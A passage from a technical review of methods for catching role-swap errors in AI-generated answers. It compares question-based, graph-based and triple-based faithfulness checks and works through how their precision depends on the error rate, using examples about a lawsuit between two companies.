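Older methods also use questions, but they have a model answer each question from the source and then compare the two answers. The question itself can contain the error. "Whom did Morrow sue?" assumes that Morrow sued somebody, and a model answering from the news item might answer with the other company, Halden, which would match the false sentence. QASemConsistency avoids this by replacing the other party with "someone".

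The word "someone" causes a problem in documents that mention several lawsuits. Suppose the item also mentioned that Morrow had sued a supplier and that a customer had sued Halden. The source would then support both pairs in the table, although Morrow never sued Halden. The formula requires both parties to be in the same event, but the separate questions can be about different events. Cattan and colleagues' human annotators saw the whole sentence and could notice this, but the entailment checkers they tested received only the source and one pair at a time. For a court file, testing the complete claim as well would be safer.

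### A report inside a sentence

Reported speech is harder. Take a faithful sentence, "Ortiz reported to the regulator that Halden had falsified test records." The parser should produce roughly these pairs:

| Pair | Supported on its own? |
|---|---|
| Who reported something? Ortiz | Yes |
| Whom did someone report something to? The regulator | Yes |
| What did someone report? That Halden had falsified test records | Yes |
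| Who falsified something? Halden | No |
| What did someone falsify? Test records | No |

Cattan and colleagues advise annotators to turn each pair into a statement and ask whether the source supports it. The last two pairs fail because the source reports "Halden falsified something" only as Ortiz's allegation. A strict checker therefore scores the sentence three out of five, even though it is faithful.

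A lenient checker might accept those two pairs because Ortiz's report contains them. But it would then give a perfect score to "Halden had falsified test records", which presents the allegation as a fact and produces only those two pairs. Changing the checker's threshold can't fix this, because the faithful sentence and the misleading one produce identical pairs about the falsifying. The check has to record that the falsifying is part of what Ortiz reported and test it only as that, which the third pair already does.

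A wrong name inside the report is easier to catch. If the answer had Ortiz reporting that Morrow falsified the records, the third pair would fail too.

### How well people and models judge the pairs

Cattan and colleagues had three crowd workers judge each of 3,098 pairs from news summaries, biographies and answers by AI search engines. The workers' agreement was between 0.67 and just under 0.8, where 1 is perfect. For comparison, Cattan and colleagues cite 0.58 for the FRANK annotations, which labelled whole sentences, and 0.35 for a scheme in which people highlighted the words that were wrong.

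The questions also helped workers find errors that earlier annotators had missed. In 10 of the 74 news summaries, workers marked a pair as unsupported although the earlier annotators had accepted the whole summary. Seven of those 10 summaries did contain errors, two were open to interpretation, and the workers were wrong about one.

Models did less well at judging the pairs. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 76% to 82%, depending on the kind of text, and the best small entailment checker, MiniCheck, reached 70% to 78%. These figures also cover questions about times, places and reasons, so they don't show how well the models judged roles alone. The question format seems to help. When Cattan and colleagues had a small model rewrite the pairs as plain statements, another model's accuracy fell by 3 to 6 points.

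Current models would probably do better, but the checker must be very accurate because it judges every pair in a sentence, and sentences in the test had 6.3 pairs on average. If it wrongly rejected 2% of supported pairs and its mistakes were independent, it would flag about 12% of fully correct sentences ($1-0.98^{6.3}\approx0.12$).

The method's main advantage is that it identifies which part of a sentence is wrong. For 27% of the predicates in the test, the source supported some pairs but not others. However, the method doesn't capture how separate events relate. Cattan and colleagues give the example of "John missed the train and arrived late", which produces the same pairs as "John arrived late and missed the train". With Halden, the pairs might not show whether Ortiz's report led to the lawsuit or the other way around.

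QASemConsistency doesn't seem to have become a standard tool. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) cites it as related work but compares its own checker with two others.

### Comparing graphs

A checker can also turn the source and the answer into graphs and compare them. According to *Survey of Abstract Meaning Representation* (2025), Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a common format, records who does what to whom and gives an active sentence and its passive version the same graph. "Halden sued Morrow" would therefore match "Morrow was sued by Halden", while "Morrow sued Halden" would have the two names in swapped roles. FactGraph, an earlier checker, compares summaries with their sources in this format.

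Producing an accurate graph is the difficult part. *Ontology for Policing* (2026) applies AMR to police reports, for example to record that the suspect who broke a car window also stole a wallet. Its parser reportedly scores 83.7% on SMATCH, which measures how much of a graph matches one made by people. Only some of the mismatches will be wrong roles, but a check that compares two such graphs can fail because of an error in either one. *Putting Meaning Back in Abstract Meaning Representation* (2026) uses a language model to repair the graphs. Its instructions list participant roles among the things worth correcting, but they allow at most two repairs per sentence and default to leaving the graph unchanged.

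Many recent systems use triples instead, such as (Halden, sued, Morrow), which a language model extracts from the text. Whether they catch a swap depends on how they compare the triples. The check in *LLM-based Triplet Extraction from Financial Reports* (2026) tests whether the subject and object occur in the source passage, so it would accept the swapped triple (Morrow, sued, Halden).

*Do LLMs Understand Context?* (2026) describes a more detailed comparison that could miss the swap for another reason. The method turns each triple into a sentence, treats two triples as equivalent if their embeddings are similar enough, and compares subjects and objects only in the remaining triples. The retrieval tests showed that embeddings hardly distinguish who did what, so a swapped triple could count as a match and skip the comparison of subjects and objects. *Graphing the Truth* (2025) also matches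 triples by similarity, but then uses an entailment checker to compare each one with its closest matches. A good enough checker could catch the swap.

A better check would match triples by the act and then compare agent with agent and patient with patient. It would still have to handle verbs that describe the same event from opposite sides. "Halden sold Morrow a factory" and "Morrow bought a factory from Halden" agree although their subjects differ, so a check that compared only grammatical positions would raise a false alarm.

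Plain triples also don't record who made a claim. Liu and colleagues' system, TriQua, can attach qualifiers to a triple, including one for the claim's source, so (Halden, falsified, test records) could carry a note that this is Ortiz's allegation. The verifier then marks whether the triple or a qualifier is wrong. With the largest Qwen model they used, TriQua's scores for 157 biographies differed from human scores by 0.082 on average, compared with 0.085 for a system with plain triples and 0.090 for one that keeps claims as sentences. The improvement is small, and biographies are not much of a test for allegations. A qualifier also can't have its own qualifiers, so a newspaper's account of what Ortiz told the regulator would not fit easily.

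Some checkers also use outside knowledge. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) adds evidence from a knowledge graph when it checks medical claims. This could help with well-established relations between drugs and diseases, but a knowledge graph is unlikely to contain a lawsuit between two small companies.

These methods are promising because they make roles explicit, but there is no direct comparison of how many role swaps they catch and how many a good LLM judge catches when told to check who did what.

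### Checking whose evidence it is

Caruzzo and colleagues tested a check that flags cited evidence when it doesn't apply to the entity in the question. For example, it flags a trial of drug Y if the user asked about drug X, even if the answer says only "treatment". Compared with human labels, 97.0% of the check's flags were correct, and it caught 98.7% of the errors.

They state that no existing framework performs this check. That may be true of general RAG tools, but medicine has related checks. ConText, an older rule-based method, tests whether a symptom mentioned in a patient's notes is the patient's own or someone else's. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which appeared a month after Caruzzo and colleagues' paper, counts a claim as supported only if the evidence belongs to the right patient and the right encounter with the health service.

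### Why precision depends on the error rate

The 97.0% is the check's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. Precision depends on how common errors are, so it can be much lower in another system. Let $\pi$ be the share of answers that contain the error, $R$ the share of those errors that the check catches (its recall), and $F$ the share of correct answers that it wrongly flags. Out of all answers, $\pi R$ are errors it catches and $(1-\pi)F$ are false alarms, so

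$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}$$

If the precision $P$ is known, the false-alarm rate follows:

$$F=\frac{\pi R\,(1-P)}{(1-\pi)\,P}$$

Suppose the 97.0% precision applies to the deployed clinical system, where 7.8% of the drug and disease pairs had the error. Then $F$ is about 0.26%. In 10,000 answers, the check would catch 770 of the 780 errors and raise 24 false alarms. If only 1% of the answers had the error, the same check would catch 99 of the 100 errors in 10,000 answers and raise about 26 false alarms, so its precision would fall to 79%.

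This calculation assumes that precision was 97.0% at an error rate of 7.8%, and the paper's abstract doesn't establish that. Caruzzo and colleagues adjusted their figures by inverse probability weighting, which gives more weight to kinds of cases that the labelled sample underrepresents. The abstract doesn't specify whether the weighted figures represent the deployed system or the benchmark, where the error was far more common under the hardest conditions. If half of the answers behind the 97.0% contained the error, $F$ would be about 3.1%, nearly twelve times as high:

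| Error rate where the check is used | Precision if 97.0% was measured with 7.8% errors | Precision if 97.0% was measured with 50% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 98% | 84% |
| 7.8% | 97% | 73% |
| 1% | 79% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 28% | 3% |

A company planning to use such a check should therefore ask for its false-alarm rate as well as its precision. The bottom rows are the most relevant to role swaps, because swaps are probably rare in answers from strong models. The table assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same from one collection to another, but they may change, for example if some of the parties share a name.

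### What a system can do when a check fails

The simplest response is to withhold the sentence. Yan and colleagues did this with the lowest-scoring fifth of their medical summaries. If their faithfulness figures count sentences, withholding removed about 16 unfaithful and 4 faithful sentences out of every 100. That is a reasonable exchange, but 22 of the remaining 80 were still unfaithful. Their check relies on attention, so a role check could have quite different error rates.

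Rewriting preserves more of the answer. *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025) describes a system that splits an answer into smaller facts, finds evidence for each, and revises those that the evidence contradicts. To correct "Morrow sued Halden", a system only needs to swap the two names. But if it flags a correct sentence by mistake, the rewrite can make that sentence false, as happened with some of the automatic corrections in the study of heart guidelines. The system should therefore check the new sentence too.

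In *VERGE*, Hooman, Nigam and colleagues (2026) built this kind of repeated checking into a system that searches doctors' notes for six symptoms of bowel cancer and for a family history of the disease. One language model step proposes each finding with its evidence. Another tests whether the evidence is in the note, whether it supports the finding, and whether the symptom is the patient's own. If the finding fails, a further step proposes a correction, which must pass its own tests. If a claim is still unresolved after five rounds, the system refers it to a person.

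On 4,033 findings labelled by a clinician, precision rose from 76.4% with VERGE's first step alone to 84.9% with the whole system. A rule-based system that included ConText had almost the same precision, 84.6%, but it found only 61.3% of the true findings. On a measure that counts both false and missed findings, the rule-based system scored 0.689 and VERGE scored 0.730. The improvement comes from all of VERGE's tests together, so it doesn't show how much was due to checking whose symptom it was.

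VERGE referred only 1.5% of claims to a person, or about 60 claims from at most one note in ten. This doesn't mean the other claims were right, though the low number is encouraging for hospitals with little staff time. The system stops when the correcting step leaves a label unchanged, so it can keep an error that the same model makes twice.

When a system refers a claim to a person, it can save time by showing the evidence. *eTracer* (2026) splits a response into claims and lists the supporting and contradicting evidence for each. A reviewer who saw "Morrow sued Halden" next to the first sentence of the news item could check the claim in seconds.

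Quoting the source instead of paraphrasing it avoids new wording. *RAGSmith* (2025) describes GopherCite, an early system that learned to quote supporting passages and to decline when the evidence was insufficient. For role claims, the quotation must include the whole sentence and enough context to show who said it, or readers could still mistake an allegation for a fact.

If no passage settles who acted, the system should decline to answer. Models often fail to do this unprompted. *GaRAGe* (2025) reports that the best model it tested declined in only 31% of cases where none of the passages was relevant. A separate check can enforce the refusal, but each false alarm then withholds a correct answer from the user. A false-alarm rate of 0.26% would withhold about one correct answer in 390, and a rate of 3.1% would withhold about one in 33.

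All of these responses take time, and few measurements of the delay have been published. QASemConsistency would need about 63 judgments for a ten-sentence answer, after the parser has generated the questions. At half a second each, these would take about half a minute in sequence, though a system could run many at once. Rewriting adds rounds that can't all run at the same time. A faster design would use the full check only for sentences in which two or more parties from the source could have filled the same role.

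### What a role check cannot catch

A role check depends on extracting the roles correctly, but the extraction can contain the same error the check is meant to detect. *GraphMERT* (2025) found reversed relations among triples extracted by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, including one in which a stroke caused the embolism. *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) lists confusing a container with its contents as a typical error. *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) tells its grader to look for such errors, giving the example of a triple in which the theory of relativity developed Einstein.

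They can also be rare. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) examined 6,014 triples that a research agent had extracted and found that 0.27% distorted a relation's direction or meaning. Even this rate matters if swaps themselves are uncommon. Suppose a check extracts one triple from the source and one from the answer, and reverses each with probability $q$, independently. It gives the wrong verdict when it reverses exactly one of them, which has the probability

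$$2q(1-q)$$

With $q=0.27\%$, that is about 0.54%. Among 10,000 role claims with 100 swaps, the check would catch 99 swaps and raise about 53 false alarms, so about a third of its flags would be wrong. This estimate treats every distortion as a reversal, which is too pessimistic, but it also assumes that the comparison never fails.

Unresolved names cause a different kind of failure. From "He founded the company", a system can extract the triple (He, founded, the company), which has the roles in the right order but doesn't identify the founder. If an earlier step has replaced "he" with the wrong name, the check will compare the wrong person's roles and may find a match. The check also can't distinguish namesakes, such as the two Haldens, unless it receives the question and more detail about each company.

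The check also misses errors in the source. If Morrow sued Halden but the reporter wrote the reverse, the answer "Halden sued Morrow" matches the article and passes. Correcting the error would require a second source, such as the court record, and a rule for deciding which source to trust.

A role check also cannot make up for a passage that the search missed. If the search returns only the older report about unpaid invoices, the check will accept "Morrow sued Halden" as an answer to a question about the recent suit. If the search returns nothing about a lawsuit, the check will reject even the correct answer, because there is no passage to compare it with.

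### Evidence from products

Little evidence comes from products in use. Caruzzo and colleagues measured how often a deployed system attached evidence to the wrong drug, but they don't report in their abstract how many errors reached users after the check was added. Hooman and colleagues tested VERGE in a pilot study on past records from one health system in Dallas. The legal research companies advertised built-in checks, but in the 2024 audit their tools still attributed other people's arguments to courts.

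No vendor seems to have published results for a live check of who did what to whom. Companies may use such checks without describing them publicly. To show that one works, a vendor could run the same questions with the check on and off, then have people count the role errors that reached the user and the correct answers that didn't.
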